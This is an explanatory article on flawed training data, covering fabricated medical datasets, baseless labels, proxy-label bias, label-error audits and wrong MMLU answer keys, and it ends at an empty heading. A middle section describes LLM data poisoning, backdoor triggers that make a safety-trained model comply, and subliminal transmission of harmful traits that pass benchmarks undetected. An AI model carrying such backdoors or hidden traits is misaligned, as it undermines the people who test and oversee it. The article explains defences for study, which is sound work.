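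These oddities led the team to suspect that someone had fabricated the data, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026). They don't prove fabrication, because someone could have started with real records, copied some of them and deleted every patient with missing values. The published study makes the more cautious claim that nobody can verify the data's authenticity. That is reason enough to keep the data out of medical decisions, because a doctor can't tell whether a model suits a patient without knowing whose records it was trained on.

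Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built prediction models on the two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used clinically, and a medical device patent cited one. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that researchers had built 11 more into computer or phone tools, including two stroke risk calculators that were still online. 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles included practical recommendations.

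The reported evidence of clinical use comes from the articles themselves. Retraction Watch describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, one that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and one whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. These statements don't show how many patients, if any, the models affected.

Each new paper made the data look more respectable. When Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, questioned one article, its corresponding author replied by citing 25 others that had used the same dataset. Eighty-six review articles also cited the models, and few readers of a review check the original data. Several papers named a source for the stroke data, but they disagreed about it. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, one mentioned clinical volunteers, and another mentioned health records from the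 consulting firm McKinsey.

*Scientific Reports* had retracted three of the papers by May 2026, and QUT counted seven retractions across all journals by 10 July, about 6% of the 125. The editors could retract papers without proving fabrication. In a June retraction notice quoted by the pseudonymous blogger Smut Clyde (2026) in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, the editors said they had lost confidence in the results because the provenance and validity of the datasets "cannot be confirmed".

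Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require provenance reporting, and they want Kaggle to remove the two datasets. Kaggle replied that the datasets don't break its rules and that it relies on users to describe what they upload. It also said that synthetic data is legitimate for developing and comparing software, but not as evidence for medical decisions. That distinction is reasonable, but users can follow it only if the dataset's page labels the data as synthetic.

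Some researchers limit their claims to suit their data. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, a 2026 paper, used its 1,000 records only to compare methods because its authors couldn't confirm whether the records came from real patients. Even that comparison may not hold for real patients' records, on which a different method could do better.

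### Labels that nobody had checked

A dataset can also pair real images with baseless labels. Since 2023, more than a dozen papers have reported models that predict blood type from fingerprints. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that researchers in Australia traced the images to what appears to be a single collection, which never recorded anyone's blood type.

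*Predicting Blood Type* (2025), which did record its participants' blood groups, found no significant relationship between blood group and fingerprint pattern. If someone had added the labels at random, the models should have done no better than chance on new people, so the papers' high accuracy suggests leakage as well, such as copies of one print in both the training and test sets.

In the best-known case, a retired engineer uploaded 2,940 photographs of children's faces to Kaggle in 2019, half of them labelled as autistic. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) explains that the engineer had taken the pictures from websites related to autism without verifying them. By December 2025, more than 90 published papers had used the data, and the publisher Springer Nature had reportedly retracted or removed nearly 40 publications.

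After Kaggle took the photographs down, the engineer posted them elsewhere and other users uploaded their own versions, one of which had grown to 3,374 images. A researcher who found one of these copies might not have known that Kaggle had removed the original. A hash could identify an exact copy, but not one with added pictures.

Felix Ritchie, a data governance researcher whom Dominy interviewed, wants a register of validated datasets, and wants journals to refuse papers that use any others. His colleague Elizabeth Green is wary of restricting access to data, and points to an open collection of skin images that helps doctors diagnose rare conditions. Validation also costs money. A health data centre in Manitoba employs full-time staff to check new data, but a site with half a million user uploads could hardly check them all. It might be more practical to require proof of the data's origin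 only when someone proposes to use a model on patients.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training examples to change how a model behaves, whereas the cases so far may have involved only carelessness. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Developers of language models have to take poisoning seriously because strangers can edit some of the web pages in their training text.

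Earlier research assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input.

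The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples that taught it to comply after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the backdoor worked.

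The study by Souly and colleagues shows that, for the backdoors it tested, developers shouldn't expect a larger dataset to dilute the poison, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and earlier studies disagree about whether it would. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The models were also far smaller than the best ones of 2026, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn.

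### Harmless-looking data from another model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and this text can pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats.
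2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They train a "student" model on those sequences, which never mention cats.
4. They ask the student about something else, such as its favourite animal.

The student sometimes says it likes cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also transmitted harmful tendencies this way. They didn't see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

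A simplified calculation suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through training, which changed its parameters by a small amount Δ*T*. Its outputs on the number sequences then change by about *J*Δ*T*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student starts from the same parameters and takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, its own parameters change by

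Δ*S* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ*T*,

where *η* is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ*T* · Δ*S* = *η* ‖*J*Δ*T*‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the subject of the training data. The movement could still be too small to pass on the trait. If the student starts from different parameters, its *J* is different and the guarantee disappears.

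*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, the risk depends on how a developer trains the student model as well as on the data. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

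### What each defence can detect

**Source control** means recording where each piece of data came from and who could change it, and storing hashes of the data. The records can reveal an unknown supplier, and the hashes can reveal a file that someone altered after download. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that datasheets already cover much of what a security team needs and would require only a few extra questions. But a hash doesn't help if the page was already poisoned when the developer first copied it, and a trusted contractor can supply bad examples. Source control is more useful against subliminal learning, because a developer who knows which model wrote the data can check whether that model shares a base model with the student.

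**Filtering** removes suspicious documents before training. If the 260 billion tokens were all in documents of 1,680 tokens, a person who read 10,000 of them at random would have only about a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic filter can check every document, and it doesn't have to catch every poisoned one. A filter that caught 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few to work in the experiments, and mistakenly removing a few clean documents would do little harm.

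But the filter can only remove poison it can detect. A fluent document with a false claim is harder to spot than gibberish, and the teacher's number sequences contain nothing about cats to remove. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack in which a model learned responses that never appeared in its training text.

**Comparison training runs** can expose a bad source without anyone recognising the bad records. The developer trains one model with the suspect source and another without it, keeps everything else the same, and compares how the two models behave. Repeating both runs with different random starting points helps separate the source's effect from chance. For subliminal learning, the fairest comparison is with a student trained on numbers that the same teacher generated without the instruction about cats.

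Full training runs are expensive, so a developer could make them smaller by cutting the trusted data and keeping all of the suspect source. This would be better than using a random 1% of all the data, because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The random sample would contain only two or three of the 250 poisoned documents, and the backdoor would probably not appear. Keeping all of the suspect source helps little if that source is the whole web. The comparison also fails if both runs contain the poison, or if nobody tests the behaviour that changed.

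**Tests of the trained model** have the same weakness. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data. They also behaved normally when given phrases similar to the trigger, so a tester could come close to the trigger and still see nothing wrong. Tests work better for traits that show up without a trigger, such as a fondness for cats, if someone thinks to test for them. Researchers are developing methods that search a model for hidden triggers, but finding none doesn't prove the model is clean.

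## Labels that record the wrong outcome, 2019 to 2026

Every label in a dataset can be authentic and accurate but still record the wrong outcome. An insurer's files, for example, may record exactly what each patient's care cost last year. A model trained on those files learns to predict spending, even if its builders call the score "health risk", and spending can be very low for a sick person who can't get to a clinic.

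### Health costs as a label for health needs

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outsiders can rarely study a commercial algorithm in detail, but these researchers had its inputs, scores and label. They also had later health records and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

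The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the scores only with the label would have found little sign of bias.

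Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

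They then trained three new models, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

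Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The top group's share of chronic illness rose by about 40%, and its share of spending fell by about a quarter.

The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which came from a simulation rather than a new label. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

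The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies the manufacturer as Optum and reports that the company called the study's conclusions "misleading", because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. In the study, 19.2% of the patients whom the hospital enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. At this hospital, then, the doctors' extra information corrected little of the gap.

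### The audit, step by step

Other teams can use the same procedure:

1. State the target outcome in words, before looking at which data are available. Here it was a patient's need for care.
2. Obtain a second measure of that outcome, one that doesn't share the label's suspected fault.
3. Compare the second measure across groups among people with the same score. If *H* is health and *R* is the score, E[*H* | *R*, Black] should equal E[*H* | *R*, white].
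4. Retrain the model on alternative labels, keeping everything else the same, and compare which people it ranks highest.

The third step compares people with equal scores because the health system treats them alike. A difference in the groups' average scores wouldn't be enough to show bias, since one group may be sicker.

The second step is the hardest. Obermeyer and colleagues counted chronic conditions, but a condition is recorded only if a doctor diagnoses it, and diagnosis also depends on access to care. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If doctors had missed more illness in Black patients, the true gap would be larger than Obermeyer and colleagues found. The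 blood tests, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, showed a gap in the same direction.

### Why more data does not help

Write the label *Y*′ as the true outcome *Y* plus an error *e*. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average label among people with the same inputs *X*:

E[*Y*′ | *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*] + E[*e* | *X*].

With more data, the model's predictions get closer to the whole right-hand side, including the error. If the average error is the same for everyone, each prediction is off by the same amount and the ranking of patients stays correct. If the error depends on the inputs, the model learns it along with the real pattern. Its mean squared error, judged against the true outcome, approaches

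E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(E[*e* | *X*])²].

The first term is variation that these inputs can't predict. The second comes from the label, and adding more records doesn't reduce it. Random label errors that average zero for every kind of patient would cancel out.

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients are equally ill. A health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on group A and $1,500 on group B, whose members find it harder to get appointments.

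| Conditions | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 5 | 150 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | 300 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | 500 | $6,000 | $4,500 |

A programme fills 250 places using a model that predicts costs perfectly. It admits the 200 patients in group A with five or six conditions, but only the 50 in group B with six. Ranking patients by number of conditions would have given each group about 125 places. The cost label therefore cuts group B's share from 50% to 20%.

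The third step of the audit would reveal the problem. Among patients with a predicted cost of $6,000, those in group A have three conditions and those in group B have four, even though the cost prediction is exactly right for both groups.

If need is measured as the cost of full care, $2,000 per condition, the formula gives a label error of zero in group A and −$500 per condition in group B. For a group B patient with five conditions, the error is −$2,500. Adding a million more records would not correct it, because the recorded cost of such patients would still be $7,500.

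A model can learn an error in one group's labels only if its inputs help it tell the groups apart. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, varied how strongly the other inputs revealed group membership, and left the test labels unchanged. Wrong labels combined with inputs that revealed group membership could do far more harm than having few examples from the group. Collecting more examples is therefore a poor remedy if their labels have the same fault.

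### When fewer inputs predict better

In the invented example, removing each patient's group from the model's inputs wouldn't help if the inputs still included past costs, because a patient with four conditions who cost $6,000 last year must be in group B.

Suppose the builders remove past costs too, leaving only the number of conditions. The model now predicts the average of the two groups, $1,750 per condition. It predicts costs less accurately, but it ranks patients correctly by need and predicts need more accurately. For patients with four conditions, the errors in predicting need change from $0 in group A and −$2,000 in group B to −$1,000 in both, which halves the mean squared error.

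Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove when this happens. Let *Z* be the input that the builders might drop and *X* the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, dropping *Z* improves predictions of the true outcome whenever

Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs.

In words, among people who are otherwise alike, a higher *Z* goes with a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. A more general version of the theorem also covers the invented example, in which past cost is unrelated to need once the model includes the number of conditions.

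In the main example, judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another offence, but the models they consult are trained on arrests. Suppose police make an arrest for half the offences in one neighbourhood and a fifth of those in another. A person from each neighbourhood has two past arrests, which suggests about four offences by the first and ten by the second. Suppose also that people's offence counts tend to move halfway back towards an average of six.

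| | Past arrests | Likely past offences | Expected future offences | Expected future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed neighbourhood | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lightly policed neighbourhood | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1.6 |

A model that uses neighbourhood as an input correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, so a judge who reads the score as a risk of offending will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model without that input gives them equal scores, which is less wrong.

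Whether leaving out the neighbourhood helps depends on how neighbourhood relates to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this with 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. They had real records of later arrests but had to simulate the offences, because nobody observes them all. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped when they assumed that people in heavily policed areas offended less than otherwise similar people elsewhere, and hurt when they assumed sufficiently more offending. Builders can calculate how an input relates to the label, but they have to assume how it relates to an unobserved outcome.

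Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check the health case more directly, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. At every programme size they tried, a model trained to predict costs from 150 inputs found fewer high-need patients than one with 128 inputs, which left out past costs and demographics. This doesn't justify smaller models in general, because they also prove that extra inputs don't hurt on average if the label differs from the outcome only by independent noise.

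Choosing inputs is harder with text, because the numerical summaries that models use can encode gender even after someone deletes the obvious markers. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes describing each case by criteria that experts have linked to the outcome of interest, and predicting from those criteria instead.

### Measurement models

Another option is to keep the input and describe how the label goes wrong. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) recommend doing this with a measurement model, an approach borrowed from the social sciences. A measurement model is an explicit statistical account of how something that matters, such as need for care, produces the data people can record.

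Their simplest example is height. A ruler reading equals the person's true height plus an error, and if the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. Heights on dating websites need a different model because men exaggerate more often than women, and by larger amounts, so averaging thousands of profiles would still give the wrong answer. Training on costs also assumes a measurement model, in which need equals cost without error, but builders rarely write this assumption down and test it.

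Jacobs and Wallach suggest testing reliability as well as validity. One respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the next year, and it is hard to believe his teaching changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit system, which pays welfare benefits, measured a claimant's income over monthly periods counted from the date they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month if both payments fell in the same period. The system's developers could have found this by moving the start date and checking whether the measured income changed.

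They also warn that a risk score based on arrests will probably agree with other scores based on arrests, which doesn't show that any of them measures offending.

Mikhaeil and colleagues used a measurement model to predict diabetes from survey data in which the label was a past diagnosis. If 10% of both insured and uninsured people have diabetes, estimates of missed cases imply that 8.4% of insured people but only 7.1% of uninsured people have a diagnosis. An ordinary model with insurance as an input would therefore make uninsured people look healthier. In the measurement model, Mikhaeil and colleagues assumed that uninsured people's symptoms must be more severe before a doctor diagnoses them, and took the size of that difference from earlier research.

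The survey also included blood sugar measurements, so Mikhaeil and colleagues could check their model's predictions against them. The model performed almost as well as one trained on true diabetes status, and better than ordinary models with or without insurance as an input. But when they put wrong assumptions into a similar model of arrests and offences, its accuracy fell and its errors again depended on the neighbourhood.

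### When decisions change the labels

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates measurement, where builders choose a stand-in for the outcome, from prediction, where they train a model to predict that stand-in. The usual accuracy score on held-out data tests only the prediction. The paper uses causal diagrams to identify five ways a label can mislead.

| Problem | Example |
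|---|---|
| Measurement error | Costs stand in for health needs |
| Intervention effects | A programme prevents a patient's decline, so the records make that patient look low-risk |
| Selective labels | Courts see whether released defendants are arrested again, but not what detained ones would have done |
| Selection bias | Judges released members of one group less often, so the data contain few of their outcomes |
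| Confounding | A doctor acted on a symptom that also affected the outcome but never entered the data |

A better label can fix the first problem, but the other four arise when decisions affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it. These four also matter for care management. Some very ill patients may gain little from extra appointments, although health systems assume that the neediest patients will benefit most. Finding out who benefits requires estimating what would happen to each patient with and without the programme, and a randomised trial would provide the most direct evidence.

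Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the "Oracle Test", which Chouldechova and colleagues proposed. In this test, builders imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them about using it. The support firm's Model A predicted its label perfectly but was often wrong about the customer.

### When nobody can observe the outcome

Audits need some evidence about the true outcome, and that evidence may be unavailable, as it is for offences. Other outcomes are known too late, so builders use an earlier measure as a substitute, as medical trials do with surrogate endpoints. Builders then check the substitute against the real outcomes once those are known.

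People may also disagree about what the outcome should be. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and predicted cost is a reasonable label for that purpose. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disagreements are about values, so builders should say which outcome they chose instead of presenting the choice as technical.

**Sensitivity analysis** measures how wrong a label would have to be to change a conclusion. In the invented example, a group B patient with five conditions falls behind a group A patient with four if the system spends less than $1,600 per condition on group B, which is 20% less than it spends on group A. A health system may know whether its spending gap is likely to exceed 20% even if it doesn't know the exact gap.

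In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined how biased data affects fairness metrics, which compare a model's results across groups. They judged that 69% of the realistic benchmark datasets they reviewed used a biased proxy as the label. For one model trained to have equal error rates across groups, they found that the rates could differ by the maximum possible amount if up to 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing. This is a worst case, and knowing more about which labels are wrong would reduce the possible difference. Comparing only how often each group receives a favourable prediction was more robust because it doesn't use the outcome, but for the same reason it can't show whether the predictions are right.

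**Several imperfect measures** can sometimes replace a perfect one. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses at least three error-prone labels for each item, which may come from different people or language models. An older method, latent class analysis, shows why three can be enough. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible patterns, and because the patterns' frequencies add up to 100%, only seven are independent. This matches the number of unknowns, which is also seven: the true rate of "yes" and two error rates for each label.

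This calculation requires the labels' errors to be independent once the truth is known. Costs, diagnoses and prescriptions would not meet that condition, since none of them records the illness of a patient who never sees a doctor. Three language models trained on similar text might also make the same mistakes.

Having several proxies also helps when testing a finished model. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model on one proxy and checking its predictions against the others. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds a comparison with something the model shouldn't be predicting, such as race or gender. A model could predict an acceptable proxy fairly well but predict race or gender even better.

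**Measuring the outcome well in a small sample** is the most direct solution when the outcome is observable but expensive to measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small for training can still show which inputs improve predictions of the true outcome. It can also be large enough for an audit. Suppose a health system examines 100 patients from each group who have the same score, and the number of conditions per patient has a standard deviation of 2. A gap of one condition between the groups' averages, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found, would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero, which is very unlikely to be chance.

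The health system would have to choose those patients at random and make sure it could examine them, perhaps by paying for their transport or visiting them at home. If it examined only the patients who came to the clinic on their own, the sample would leave out many of the people whose needs the cost label misses.

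## Wrong labels, wrong answer keys and faulty tests, 2021 to 2026

The insurer's files recorded each patient's costs correctly, and the mistake was treating cost as a measure of need. Other labels are wrong, as when a photograph of a fox is labelled "dog", an exam key gives B when the answer is C, or a software test fails code that works. Checking every label in a large dataset by hand costs about as much as labelling it again, so most auditors use a model to pick out suspicious labels and have people check those.

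### Confident learning, step by step

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, described one way to pick them out:

1. **Get out-of-sample probabilities.** Use cross-validation so that each example's probabilities come from a model that did not train on that example. A model that had trained on the mislabelled fox might have memorised the wrong label.
2. **Set a threshold for each class.** The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the model gives to the examples labelled "dog".
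3. **Fill in a count table.** For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out. Count the rest by given label and likely label.
4. **Flag the examples** whose likely label differs from the given one.

Here is the method on ten invented photographs.

| Photo | Given label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Likely label |
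|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | Dog |
| 2 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog |
| 3 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog |
| 4 | Dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | Dog |
| 5 | Dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | **Fox** |
| 6 | Fox | 0.20 | 0.80 | Fox |
| 7 | Fox | 0.30 | 0.70 | Fox |
| 8 | Fox | 0.40 | 0.60 | Fox |
| 9 | Fox | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| 10 | Fox | 0.80 | 0.20 | **Dog** |

The threshold for "dog" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.15, which is 0.75. The threshold for "fox" is 0.55. The count table is therefore:

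| | Likely dog | Likely fox |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dog | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled fox | 1 | 3 |

The method flags photos 5 and 10. A simpler rule, which flags every photo where the model's top guess differs from the label, would also flag photo 9. The method doesn't flag photo 9 because this model tends to assign higher probabilities to dogs than to foxes, and 0.55 is low for a dog.

The auditor can also use the table to estimate the total number of errors. The table includes only four of the five photos labelled "fox", so the auditor scales that row up to five, which turns one error into 1.25. Adding the one error in the "dog" row gives 2.25 errors in ten photos, or 22.5%.

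Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones. One condition is that the chance of a picture getting a particular wrong label depends only on its correct label. A leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but a blurred leopard must be no more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than a sharp one. Another condition is that the model's probabilities, even if inaccurate, fall on the right side of a threshold.

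Real mistakes often break the first condition, because people mislabel difficult pictures more often. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the method's flags with human judgements on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that they did not match well. The method also can't detect a mistake that the labellers made consistently. If they labelled every fox in snow as a dog, the model would learn to do the same, and the method would not flag those labels. It would not flag the insurer's cost labels either.

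### An audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten of the most common datasets for images, text and sound. They showed each flagged example, with its given label and the model's suggestion, to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it.

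| Dataset | Contents | Flagged | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

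Across all ten datasets, the average error rate was at least 3.3%. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags overall, so deleting every flagged example without checking would discard many good ones. On CIFAR-10, four out of five flags were false alarms. False alarms in other datasets included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane.

The method also missed many errors. Experts examined about 1,900 ImageNet pictures, roughly half of them unflagged, and spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' five. They found label errors in 41% of the flagged pictures and 16% of the others. Since most pictures were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the true error rate is closer to 20% than 6%. That estimate counts a label as an error even if it was correct but a second label also fitted, and such cases made up more than half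 of the errors found in unflagged pictures. The experts preferred a different label to the given one in only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures.

Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models. The ranking changed much more when Northcutt and colleagues tested the models only on the pictures with corrected labels. NASNet-large, which ranked first by the original labels, came 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned more of the labellers' habitual mistakes.

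A dataset with more errors could therefore rank models differently. If a share *N* of the test examples originally had wrong labels, a model's accuracy on the corrected test is

(1 − *N*) × accuracy on the other examples + *N* × accuracy on the corrected examples.

On ImageNet, *N* is about 2.9%, and the larger ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18. ResNet-18 overtakes it when *N* reaches about 9%. At that point, ResNet-18's lead on the corrected examples must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the rest, since 0.91/0.09 is about 10.

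The comparison is weakened because the team used ResNet-50's predictions to find the ImageNet errors. The corrected pictures are those where the workers preferred ResNet-50's predicted label to the original, so ResNet-50 was bound to do well on them, and it rose from 20th place to second. ResNet-18 has a similar design and may have benefited too. The reversal holds for these pictures, but it might be smaller for errors found in some other way.

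### Duplicates and pictures that do not belong

Confident learning looks only for wrong labels. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfClean, a tool that also looks for near duplicates and off-topic images, such as a blank scan. It trains a network on the images without their labels, so that similar images get similar numerical summaries. The pairs with the closest summaries are probable duplicates. The tool then merges similar images into groups and flags images that join a large group last as possibly off topic. To find wrong labels, it checks whether an image is closer to one with a different label than to any with its own.

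The tool estimated that 14.8% of the images in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs of skin conditions, were near duplicates. Removing the problem images from the test set lowered one simple classifier's score by about 4 points, probably because copies had been in both the training and test sets.

The tool's automatic mode found problems in less than 1% of ImageNet, while the Mechanical Turk workers had confirmed problems in 6%, so a low count doesn't mean a dataset is clean. The tool can also mistake a rare disease for an off-topic picture. Gröger and colleagues want a person to confirm every removal from a test set, and they advise against changing test labels because selective correction can bias the score.

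### Twelve models against the answer key

Students collected the questions in MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from free websites. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-checked 5,700 of them and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors. It found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. Some errors came from copying, such as recording the answer as C when the source gave B.

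By 2026 models were good enough at such questions that their disagreement with the key was evidence that the key was wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve chose the same answer on 69 questions where the key gave a different one. The earlier re-check had already settled 34 of these, and Yue and Vance resolved 29 of the other 35. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases. Six remained unresolved, so the key was wrong in at least 91% of the disputes.

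One question is what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. The answer key has both falling, but the models all answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right because the purchase adds to consumption and subtracts the same amount from net exports, and American production doesn't change.

The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, the experts chose an option that differed from both the key and the models' answer. A benchmark's maintainers should therefore not simply replace the key with the models' answer.

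Checking only for unanimous disagreement with the key also misses many errors. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys the earlier re-check had corrected, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those keys. Part of the reason is that if each model had a 95% chance of giving the right answer and their mistakes were independent, all twelve would be right only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). Models may also split on an ambiguous question, or have learned the wrong key from their training data.

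### When models agree on a wrong answer

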